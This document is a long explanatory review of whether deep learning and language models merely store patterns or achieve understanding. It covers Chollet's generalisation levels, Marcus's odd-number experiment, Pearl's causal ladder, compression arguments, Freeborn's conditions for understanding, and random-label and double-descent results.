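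It also explains some odd failures. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would say that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same. The web has many copies of a trick question about one kilo of each, and the model gave the stored answer to that question. Developers fixed that case, but Chollet regards such fixes as patches that don't remove the cause. He explains sensitivity to wording in a similar way, since a reworded prompt is a slightly different address. If the model understood the request, he argues, it wouldn't matter whether the prompt said "rewrite" or "rephrase".

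Chollet thinks the stored programs are also unreliable. A network transforms its input smoothly, which suits recognising a face but not procedures with exact steps, such as carrying digits in addition. A few lines of Python can sort a list of any length, but Chollet says a network trained to sort five numbers needs a huge number of examples, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be retrained to sort ten.

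### Local and extreme generalisation

Chollet classifies systems by how far they can generalise beyond their experience. Local generalisation means handling new cases that vary in ways the training data covered thoroughly, such as a photograph of a cat from another angle. Broad generalisation means handling surprises within one wide field, as a robot would if it could make coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalisation means adapting to situations unlike any encountered before, with little or no new data. Chollet says that people and some animals are capable of extreme generalisation, but that deep learning has achieved only local generalisation.

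His main example is landing a rocket on the moon. A network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches, spread densely over the possible settings, to learn which launch settings work. People can succeed in one or a few attempts because they worked out the physics.

Chollet bases this contrast on a theory of two kinds of abstraction. Value-centric abstraction groups things by similarity, as when someone who sees many beetles in a garden sorts them by how they look and forms a typical example of each group. Chollet thinks deep learning is very good at this. Program-centric abstraction finds exactly matching structure, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code have the same structure and replaces both with one general function. It can work from as few as two examples, and Chollet says deep learning has almost no ability to produce it. He allows that there is no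 sharp line between the two kinds, since a curve with enough coefficients can approximate an exact procedure.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and built-in knowledge into the ability to handle new situations. High skill alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence. He says that a program with nearly unlimited data could play video games better than any person just by looking up the most similar stored case. So it is hard to refute his view by pointing to a system's achievements without also knowing what the system learned from.

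Chollet has changed his mind about some systems. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 did about as well as people on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles he had designed to resist memorisation, and he accepted that it showed signs of "genuine fluid intelligence". He explains that such systems search for a solution or adjust their parameters while working on a problem, so they are no longer static stores. His argument now applies mainly to networks that answer directly. His examples of puzzles that defeat the best models are also out of date. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the newer ARC-AGI-3 with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

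### Marcus and the odd numbers

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had reached a similar conclusion with much smaller networks. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) lists ten limits of the method, including its need for large amounts of data, its trouble with the nested structure of sentences, and its lack of any built-in distinction between correlation and causation. He thinks many of these limits stem from one problem, which is that networks interpolate between their training examples but can't extrapolate beyond them. For example, a system that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers changed the height of the paddle.

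His clearest evidence is a 1997 experiment in which he trained networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns its input. Each number went in as binary digits, so 12 was 1100, and the training examples were all even. The networks learned to copy those numbers and could copy some even numbers they had not trained on, such as 6 and 14. They failed on every odd number. Given 1111 (15), a network might return 1110 (14). Adding hidden neurons or layers did not help.

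The failure results from how backpropagation updates weights. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the last input was always 0 during training. This made the gradient zero for every weight leading from that input, so those weights never changed. The right answer for the last output was also always 0, so the network learned to output 0 there. "Copy every digit" and "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" fit the training data equally well.

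People usually choose the first rule. Marcus attributes this to the mind's ability to represent a rule with a variable in it, such as "return x, whatever x is", and apply it to any value. *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), his essay for the magazine *Nautilus*, argues that human thought needs such rules and that networks without them can only approximate them from large samples. He also cites his work with seven-month-old infants, who learned an abstract pattern from two minutes of made-up speech. After hearing sequences like "ga ti ga", the infants could tell "wo fe wo" from "wo fe fe", although all the words were new.

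*Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2021) repeated the number test with five binary digits. An ordinary network got every even number right but only 12% of the odd ones. A convolutional network, which uses the same weights at every position, got every even and odd number right, because it learned to copy a 1 in the other positions and this carried over to the last. The failure therefore comes from giving each position its own weights and is not an inevitable result of gradient descent. Transformers also apply the same matrices at every position.

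It is debatable how much this reply concedes to Marcus. The researchers knew the rule and picked a design that suited it. Marcus had already granted that convolution solves problems of this type, but denied that deep learning had a general solution. But people have built-in preferences too. Mitchell and Bowers point out that the task is easy for people because they recognise the same two digits in matching positions. If every position had its own arbitrary symbols, so that "!h*7@" became "8j?:y", people would also struggle with a symbol they had never seen.

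Marcus later complained that researchers took two decades to recognise the main point of his result, that networks struggle when new cases come from a different distribution than the training data. He still wants to use deep learning, but combined with programs that manipulate symbols. Chollet similarly wants networks to guide a search through possible programs. A language model that writes and runs its own code is arguably already a hybrid of this kind.

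### Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for 2011, locates the limit in the data. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels:

| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? |
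| Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will it cure my headache? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

Information from one level can't answer questions at a higher level without further assumptions. Suppose a hospital has these records for 200 patients:

| Illness | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 40 | 20 | 8 |
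| Mild | 20 | 18 | 80 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 100 | 72 |

Patients who took the drug recovered less often, 58% against 72%. That is an association, written P(recovery | drug). But doctors may have given the drug mainly to the sickest patients. To find the effect of giving it to everyone, written P(recovery | do(drug)), Pearl's method takes the recovery rate within each group and weights it by the size of the group:

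P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) × P(z), summed over each value of z

Here z is the severity of the illness. Half the patients were severely ill, so the formula gives ½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.70 with the drug and ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.60 without it. The drug raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

This calculation assumes that severity came first and influenced who took the drug. But the same records could arise if a coin toss decided who took the drug and the drug itself made the illness severe. The right comparison would then be 58% against 72%, and the drug would be harmful. Collecting more records of this kind wouldn't show which account is true.

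Experiments, in turn, leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose 70% of treated patients in a trial recover and 60% of untreated ones do. The trial can't show whether a particular treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. The results are compatible with anything from 30% to 60% of patients being people who would recover whether or not they were treated, so the chance that this patient would have recovered anyway could be anywhere from 43% to 86%.

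Pearl puts deep learning at the level of association because training optimises some property of the observed data. He argues that a larger dataset or a cleverer loss function would not change this, and that human-level intelligence requires a model of how the world produces the data. *The Book of Why*, which he wrote with Dana Mackenzie, popularised the argument in 2018. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) still lists causal reasoning among the abilities that general intelligence requires and current systems lack, but allows that neural networks may yet acquire it.

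### Reading about experiments and performing them

Text, unlike the hospital records, includes reports of experiments and arguments about what would have happened otherwise. Pearl accepted this in an interview with his co-author (Mackenzie, 2023, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*) and said that the restrictions between levels no longer held for systems trained on text. He had asked ChatGPT about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on the same signal and either shot would kill the prisoner. With some prompting, it correctly answered that the prisoner would still have died if one soldier had held back. Pearl still maintained that ChatGPT had no causal model of its own and would need the same prompting for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

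*Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) makes the reply to Pearl more exact. A model that reads about a drug trial receives its data passively, but the data describe an intervention. Butkus and Kriegeskorte trained a small transformer on text in an invented language about 59,049 causal systems, each with four variables. For 1,000 of the systems, the text gave only noisy measurements, some taken after interventions, and no answers to counterfactual questions, so the model can't have memorised those answers. It answered such questions about these systems with an average error of 0.016, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always gave the average answer. However, the systems were all of one simple linear kind, and the training text contained plenty of worked answers for the other systems.

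Systems that act can collect data on their own interventions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts bandits, simple programs that try actions and learn from the rewards, on the second level. In the interview, Pearl put reinforcement learning slightly lower, at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn that a move tends to work, he said, but can't infer anything about a move it hasn't tried or about the effect of combining two interventions.

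*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford, 2023) tested whether a system could learn to experiment just from records of someone else's experiments. The agent was trained to imitate an expert that changed each of five variables in turn, observed the effects, and then used the results to raise a chosen variable. In the training records, variable D never affected variable E. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. Observation alone, without experiments, was not enough.

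*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) also objects to Pearl's framing. It argues that ordinary probability theory can express and answer causal questions, so the limit applies to purely observational data, not to statistical methods themselves.

Others think these replies give language models too much credit. Zečević and colleagues, in *Causal Parrots* (2023), suggest that models succeed on causal questions by reciting causal facts from their training text. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) likewise treats models' answers about interventions as imitations of human accounts. One test is to ask about causal systems that no text has described, where a model can't recite facts but should still succeed if it has learned a method for working out causes.

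### Melanie Mitchell and the problem of measurement

Sceptics also interpret the successes of language models differently. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) discuss inference to the best explanation, such as concluding from a wet lawn that it rained. A language model can offer the same explanation, but they argue that it does so because its training text is full of explanations, and that it cannot check them against the world. They add that a model trained only on astrology would give astrologically plausible answers.

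Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, holds a milder position. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is a form of "alien intelligence" whose mechanisms differ from those of people, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. Such methods require care. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues its questioners gave unintentionally.

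In an interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell said that coping with novelty takes something like a collection of world models and the ability to draw analogies, and that she didn't think language models had this capacity yet. But she doubted that individual people are very general in their intelligence, and attributed much of human generality to living among other people. She was undecided on whether intelligence requires a body. In her view, a model's test score isn't good evidence of what it can or can't do until researchers have ruled out other explanations, because a high score may come from a shortcut and a low one may reflect a test built around human ways of thinking.

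### Seven claims and their predictions

The pattern-recognition view combines several claims that could be true or false independently:

| Claim | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training stores examples and finds no rules. | Accuracy falls as new cases become less like the training examples, and the network contains no general procedure for producing its answers. |
| The network has no internal model. | Researchers who look inside find statistics about words or pixels, but no structure that tracks what the data describe and that the network uses for its answers. |
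| Skill is tied to familiar wording. | Changing the names, numbers or phrasing of a problem lowers scores sharply, even when the reasoning stays the same. |
| Unfamiliar tasks defeat the system. | Scores are very low on tasks unlike anything in the training data, including tasks that people find easy, and larger models of the same kind do little better. |
| The system cannot discover. | Its apparently new results turn out to be known ones or routine combinations of them. |
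| Words without contact with the world carry no meaning. | Models trained only on text make basic mistakes about physical situations that people seldom write about. |
| Human-level AI is therefore far off. | Progress across the full range of mental tasks stalls until researchers find a substantially different method. |

A network could learn an exact rule for addition and still fail at an unfamiliar puzzle. It could also learn a sound rule but apply it only when a prompt is worded in a certain way, which is close to Chollet's picture of prompts as addresses. A system that makes millions of attempts and checks each one automatically might discover a new proof without the kind of internal model Pearl requires.

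The claim about meaning, which lies behind the phrase "stochastic parrots", is partly philosophical. Some of its defenders could deny that a model's words mean anything to it even if the model behaved exactly as a person would. That version of the claim implies nothing about how AI will behave, so someone could hold it and still expect AI to outperform people at every kind of intellectual work.

The claim that human-level AI is far off also assumes that human-level intelligence requires whatever neural networks lack, and that engineers won't supply it soon. Chollet and Marcus both describe ways to supply it, so even if they are right about what is missing, human-level AI could be close.

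The strength of a claim also affects what it takes to refute it. A single clear counterexample refutes "networks never learn rules", but testing "networks learn fewer rules than people do" requires a careful comparison. Marcus has applied this standard to his opponents. He used the example of the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime, which 3, 5 and 7 seem to support but 9 disproves.

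## The case that learned patterns can amount to understanding

In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next word, which sceptics often say is all a language model does, is much more demanding than it sounds. Talking to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, he described a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and many clues. On the last page the detective gathers everyone in a room and is about to name the culprit. The next word is that name, and he thinks a model can't keep getting better at predicting it without getting better at understanding the book. In the same talk, which Alan Thompson edited and published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever argued more generally that text is "a projection of the world" and that a network that predicts text well has to learn something about the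 process that produced it.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, was blunter in a CBS News interview, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton* (2023): "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately." He gave GPT-4 a riddle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone. The answer also included a point Hinton hadn't thought of, that painting the yellow rooms would be a waste.

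### How good does the prediction have to be?

Suppose the novel has five suspects. A model that gives each a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61 on the culprit's name. A model that has learned that the least suspicious character in this genre is often guilty might give the right name 0.4, for a loss of 0.92. A model that has kept track of the alibis might give it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Following the plot therefore reduces the loss the most, but the genre pattern achieves nearly half of that reduction without following the plot. If the novel is famous, a model could also have memorized the culprit's name from reviews.

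The argument is therefore strongest for very accurate prediction of text that the model has never seen. It's weaker as a claim about any particular model, because it doesn't establish how accurate the predictions need to be. The culprit's name is also a single word in a book of perhaps 100,000, far too rare to have much effect on training by itself. But training also rewards following the plot on many other pages, because keeping track of who was in the library at nine helps a model predict what the characters say and do.

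Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple objective can produce complicated means of achieving it. They are replying to some critics who think the simplicity of next-token prediction rules out anything like thought. Evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The example refutes one argument against understanding in language models, but it doesn't establish that any model has it.

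Sutskever has also extended the argument to a claim it doesn't easily support. In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a system that learns to predict people could surpass them. Sutskever thought it could, because a good enough model of how people think should be able to extrapolate to an imaginary person with far greater ability. But sceptics dispute this kind of extrapolation, and the detective story gives no reason to expect it. In another interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever himself said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

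### Prediction as compression

Sutskever's reasoning about prediction came from an older idea about compression, that a system which compresses data very well must find the regularities in it. The link between prediction and compression is exact. A code can give likely tokens short symbols and unlikely tokens long ones, so that a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. A language model's loss is therefore the length of the text after compression with that model, apart from a change of units.

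A hypothesis H captures a pattern in data D when

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L(D) is the number of bits needed to list the data, L(H) is the number needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to list the data once the hypothesis is known. A lookup table fails this test because stating the table takes as many bits as listing the data.

If a set of 1,000 photographs is half cows and half camels, listing which are which takes one bit per photograph, or 1,000 bits. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" might take 50 bits to state and be wrong about 20 photographs. Identifying each exception by number takes another 10 bits, which brings the total to 250. A rule about the animal's shape might take 400 bits and make no mistakes. With 10,000 photographs and the same share of exceptions, the grass-and-sand rule has 200 exceptions at 14 bits each and takes 2,850 bits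 in total, while the shape rule still takes 400.

| Method | Bits to state the rule | Total for 1,000 photographs | Total for 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels | none | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Background rule | 50 | 250 | 2,850 |
| Shape rule | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Both rules compress the thousand labels, and the background rule compresses them more, but it will fail on the first cow on a beach. With 10,000 photographs, there are so many exceptions to the background rule that the shape rule compresses the labels much more. But if every cow in the collection stood on grass and every camel on sand, the background rule would take 50 bits however many photographs there were, and more of the same data would never make the shape rule the better choice.

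So compression leads to the right rule only when the data are varied enough that wrong rules would make the total description longer. The web is about as varied as data get, which helps Sutskever's case, but some accidental patterns in what people write will hold throughout it. Training also directly reduces only one part of the sum, L(D | H), and whether it tends to keep L(H) small as well is a separate question.

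Freeborn concludes that compression is necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and says that a system relying on backgrounds "compresses noise rather than signal". "Noise" isn't quite the right word, because cows do spend more time on grass than camels do. The system has learned a true regularity about where people photograph animals, but its task was to learn about the animals.

Large language models pass the compression test comfortably. The earlier scaling formula gave a loss of 1.94, or 2.8 bits per token, for a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. At that rate the text takes 3.9 trillion bits, and storing the parameters at 16 bits each takes another 1.1 trillion, for a total of about 5 trillion. Listing the tokens without compression, at 15 bits each, would take 21 trillion. However, passing the test shows only that a model has captured some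 pattern, not which one. A table of how often each letter occurs also passes, because it reduces English from 4.7 bits per letter to about 4.1, and nobody would say the table understands English.

### Sentences without their words

Removing the vocabulary from a text but keeping its structure can show which patterns a language model has captured. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in English passages with random, pronounceable nonsense, then asked language models to translate the passages into ordinary English. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "but", numbers, and endings such as "-ed" and "-ing". In one passage, "He dragged a second chair" became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". A model translated this as "He dragged a spare chair".

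The nonsense sentence on its own could describe almost anything a man might do to an object. The model also had the rest of the paragraph, but that was nonsense too. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas explain the result with a theory from linguistics that knowing a language means knowing a great many patterns, from fixed idioms to general templates such as "he baked her a muffin". Each pattern allows many readings, but the patterns in a whole paragraph together rule out most of them.

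To rule out memory, they used texts too recent for the models to have trained on. One was an ESPN article about an American football trade, which they tested on the day it appeared. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that a player had made "88 receptions for 884 yards" and that a team was offering him a one-year deal for $12 million. The scrambling had left the numbers unchanged, and they were a strong hint that the text was about football. The model got the teams wrong, and it reversed the writer's point by turning seven years of "relative mediocrity" into seasons of "steady growth".

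Another was a Reddit post from someone who had eaten a Dutch breakfast bacon raw and wanted to know if it was safe. OpenAI's o3 produced a post about the seasoning MSG that kept the trip to the shop, the taste at home, the puzzling label and the conflicting advice. When the researchers restored one word, "Netherlands", o3 produced a post about Dutch smoked beef.

In a harder test, the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK" in a passage on how federal law overrides state law. Gemini 3 Pro still recovered the subject and most of the reasoning. The passage came from a published paper, so it may have been in the model's training data. But Gemini seems to have reconstructed the passage more than recalled it, because it wrote about warnings on cigarette packets where the original discussed labels on hearing aids. No model the researchers tried ever recovered the hearing-aid example.

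Models could also learn invented words by using them. *The Gostak* is a text game in which players work out an unfamiliar vocabulary by trying commands. After ten minutes of play, a model had correctly inferred that "dape" meant a valid command and "tunk" meant something like "strike", though many of its other definitions were vague.

The examples show that models can do this, but not how often they do. The researchers scored the similarity between originals and translations for 150 passages of 250 words each, but published only a plot of the scores, with no average or success rate, and left the full results for later.

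Even so, the result is hard to explain if a language model is like a parrot or a database, since no database has an entry for "dwushed". Chollet's view of the model as a store that blends its entries explains it better. A garbled football report is similar in structure to other football reports, and blending would produce the kind of mistakes the model made, where something typical of the genre replaces what the writer said. But a store that can compare texts by structure depends much less on familiar wording than Chollet's own examples suggest.

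Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas conclude that pattern matching is "a key ingredient" of intelligence, not an alternative to it. They think everyday human reasoning works largely the same way, mistakes included, and that people manage mathematics and science by adding tools such as notation, diagrams and language. Their experiment gives less support to the claim about mathematics and science, because it shows how far pattern matching can go with language but doesn't test whether the same process could complete a long proof.

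### Freeborn's four conditions

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a system understands something. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other calculates ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time, and gets 76% because it ignores air resistance. The table is more accurate, but only the formula captures how distance depends on time and can give an answer for a time that isn't in the table.

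Freeborn, a philosopher, has worked out a middle position that makes sense of this contrast. On his account, a system understands a property of something, such as the distance an object falls, when it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the thing.
2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to the thing.
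4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The lookup table fails the second condition. The formula meets the third only if some fixed routine feeds it times in seconds and treats its output as metres, because otherwise it is just arithmetic. In a language model, the links include the tokenizer and the procedure for choosing the next token. Freeborn therefore credits understanding to the whole working system, not the network alone. The fourth condition excludes information that researchers can extract from a network but the network never uses.

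He tests for memorisation by changing details that shouldn't matter and checking whether the prediction stays the same. A system that has learned what a cow looks like should still recognise one on a beach.

Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, which Freeborn illustrates with explanations of planetary motion. Tycho Brahe recorded where Mars had been and could predict its position for a while by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler could derive those positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton could derive the ellipse from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Kepler and Newton each understood more than his predecessor because he could explain something his predecessor had to take as given.

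Freeborn then trained two small systems on Brahe's observations of Mars. The first fitted a curve to the planet's position in the sky over time. It matched the observations, including the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but it contained no orbit. The second had to base its predictions on an elliptical orbit. It arrived at a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity, or departure from a circle, of 0.096. The modern figures are about 687 days and 0.093. The second system has the better model, but Freeborn had given it the ellipse, which was the hard part of Kepler's discovery. He grants that this makes it debatable how much of the understanding belongs to the network.

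### Understanding in fragments

Most networks get no such help. Freeborn's Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that deep learning systems do acquire real understanding, but typically in separate pieces. Each piece is reliable in its own area, but few general principles connect them. One example is the addition shortcut of checking only one column ahead for a carry, which captures something true about addition but fails on 9999 + 1.

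Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can represent a patchwork as well as it can represent a unified rule. Gradient descent improves the network a little at a time, so it tends to find local fixes first. Once those fixes have brought the loss down, training puts little pressure on the network to reorganise them. Networks can still reach a unified rule, he says, if training also pushes them towards simpler solutions and the task has a simple rule that the network is able to represent.

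If understanding comes in fragments, we should expect a model to solve some hard problems and fail at some easy ones. The hypothesis therefore explains why some people see a success and conclude that the model must understand, while others see a failure and conclude that it can't, though neither conclusion follows.

A hypothesis that allows for both success and failure is hard to refute, though, unless it predicts where each will occur. Freeborn's conditions for a unified rule are a start, but they're easier to apply to a small network doing one task than to a chatbot. His examples are all small and self-contained, and he leaves language models for later work. For those, he says, researchers would first have to show that a model understands language, and then that this gives it an understanding of the world.

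### Does a thin definition change the subject?

A critic could accept all of Freeborn's results and still deny that his networks understand anything. In another of his examples, a network with 4,481 parameters learned to reproduce the surface of a doughnut from measurements at 262,144 points. The surface it learned had one hole, so Freeborn credits the system with some understanding of that property, although the training data included no explicit information about holes. But a close enough copy of a doughnut would almost inevitably have a hole. The critic will say that if this counts as understanding, Freeborn has changed what the word means.

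Chen and colleagues describe two things such a critic might find missing. One is the right kind of history. Perhaps nothing can understand strawberries without some connection to actual strawberries, however well it classifies pictures of them. The other is experience. They borrow the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she can use the word correctly. If understanding requires a history or an experience of this kind, good predictions and a good internal model won't be enough.

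Freeborn replies that he was offering a deliberately thin definition, not analysing the everyday word "understanding". He wants people on both sides to be able to say which part of the definition they think a system lacks, or what they would add. He also doubts that the everyday word is always so demanding. A child who can tell cats from dogs understands something about them without being able to explain it, and a physicist can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations. He suggests that much human understanding is piecemeal too.

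Chen and colleagues would keep several senses of "understanding" and choose among them by purpose. For a tool, performance may be all that matters. For an AI therapist, it may also matter whether the system has any history with the patient or experience of what the patient is feeling.

The thin sense of "understanding", which doesn't require experience, seems to be the right one for judging what AI systems will be able to do. Whether a system can handle a new case depends on what it has modelled and how well, so even a critic who thinks understanding also requires experience needn't expect the system to do any worse. But a system that understands one property of a thing may understand very little else about it, so claims about its understanding should be limited to what the evidence shows. Hinton went well beyond his evidence when he said, after the riddle about the paint, that GPT-4 "definitely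 understands".

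## Whether training stores examples or finds rules

If training only stored examples, a network should do no better than chance on new ones. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, found a way to make exactly that happen. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and gave each of the 50,000 training photographs a random label. A frog might now count as a truck, and nothing in the picture could help a network work out which label it had. They trained the same networks on the real labels and on the random ones:

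| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after real labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 86% | 100% | 10% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 76% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 51% | 99.3% | 11% |

All three networks also fitted the real training labels perfectly. Guessing among ten classes gets 10% right, so the networks trained on random labels had more or less memorized 50,000 answers and learned nothing that helped them label a new photograph. With the same training settings, memorizing the random labels took only a little longer than learning the real ones. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network learned 95% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

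### Why capacity couldn't explain it

Until then, the standard explanation of generalisation relied on capacity, which is how flexibly a type of model can fit arbitrary data. Suppose someone tries 20 mangoes and finds that a single cut-off in softness separates all the good ones from the bad. With the mangoes lined up by softness, the cut-off can go in 21 places, so rules of this type can produce only 21 of the roughly one million ways to label 20 mangoes good or bad. The chance that one of them would fit random labels is about 1 in 50,000, so a perfect fit is good evidence that softness matters. A model that could produce all million labellings would fit any set of labels, so its fit would not be evidence of a real pattern.

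Large networks are in that position. Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer needs only 2n + d parameters to fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each. For CIFAR-10 that is 103,072, and their networks had over a million. Gradient descent is also not limited to a small, well-behaved subset of the functions a network can represent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that if it were, training would have failed to fit the random labels.

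Another possible explanation was that engineers use techniques that discourage overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step unless the gradient offsets this. But when Zhang and colleagues turned off weight decay and stopped randomly cropping the photographs, the Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89% to 86%. The theorems about capacity remain true, but they guarantee good results only for models with limited capacity, and these networks have too much.

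The experiment refutes the simplest version of the storage claim, because a network that had only stored its examples would have scored 10% on the real labels too. It doesn't show that the networks found rules. Kernel machines make predictions by adding up similarities to stored training examples, and Sterkenburg and colleagues report that these machines can also fit their training data perfectly and generalise well. Stored examples can therefore support good generalisation if the measure of similarity is good enough.

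A network can also store examples and find a rule at the same time. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and their test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. The doubling problem with one wrong answer in the data shows how this is possible: (1, 2), (2, 4), (3, 9) and (4, 8). A function can fit all four points by following the rule y = 2x and memorising the exception with a very narrow tent of height 3 added over x = 3. This function is wrong only in a tiny interval around 3.

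### Double descent

Statisticians used to expect test error to follow a U-shape as models get bigger, because small models are too crude and large ones fit the noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to double descent, in which test error peaks around the size at which a model can just fit its training data perfectly, then falls again as the model grows. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in one set of experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 28% near the peak in error to 72% for the largest networks.

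One training example is enough to show the second descent. Suppose the right answer is always 0, but a measurement error has changed the training answer to 1. A model with one weight computes wx, and x is 0.1 for this example. The model fits the example only if w = 10, so it outputs 10 for a new case with x = 1.

If we add a second input, which is 1 for the training example and either 1 or −1 for new cases, many pairs of weights fit the example. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the pair with the smallest sum of squares, which is about 0.1 and 1, so the output for a new case is about 1 or −1. With 100 such extra inputs, each of their weights is about 0.01. Their contributions mostly cancel on new cases, and a typical output is about 0.1 or −0.1. All three models fit the bad example perfectly, but their errors on new cases are about 10, 1 and 0.1. At the peak, only one set of weights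 fits the noise. Past the peak, many sets do, and training finds one that adds little error on new cases.

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) found support for this in neural networks. The peak largely disappeared when they averaged the predictions of many networks, sampled in proportion to how plausible each was given the data.

Double descent is weaker evidence about deep learning than its fame suggests. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back three decades and shows that it also occurs in linear models, which nobody thinks have understanding. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, perhaps because common practices such as stopping training early prevent it. *From Approximation to Emergence*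 points out that double descent doesn't mean a larger model is always better. It does remove one argument for the pattern-recognition view, which is that a model big enough to memorise everything will only memorise.

### A preference for simple functions

Many functions fit the training data, so something must still select a good one. A popular answer is that networks tend towards simple functions, and part of this tendency exists before training starts. A single neuron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, illustrates this. It outputs "yes" when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a bias, is positive. There are 16 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the four possible input pairs. If the weights and bias are random draws from the same bell curve, about 55% of neurons give the same output for every pair, although only 2 of the 16 assignments do.

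Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues found a similar imbalance in deep networks. When they gave networks random weights, the networks mostly computed simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, as *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) describes. The researchers argue that because real data are highly structured, the simple functions a network tends to find are often close to the right ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the related argument that networks are biased towards functions with short descriptions.

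Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that networks may have such a bias but think the explanation is incomplete. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to good predictions, and whether a function counts as simple depends on the language used to describe it. The assumption that simple functions predict well is an assumption about the world, or about how people collect data. They may be right, but the assumption seems safe for most practical purposes, since networks generalise on a very wide range of real data. The more serious problem is that the simplest function that fits the data may be the wrong one, like the rule "grass means cow", a kind of shortcut that a later section covers.

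### From memorising to adding

None of this shows what a particular network has learned. To find that out, researchers have to examine its internal computations. The clearest case is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, written 9 + 5 ≡ 2 (mod 12).

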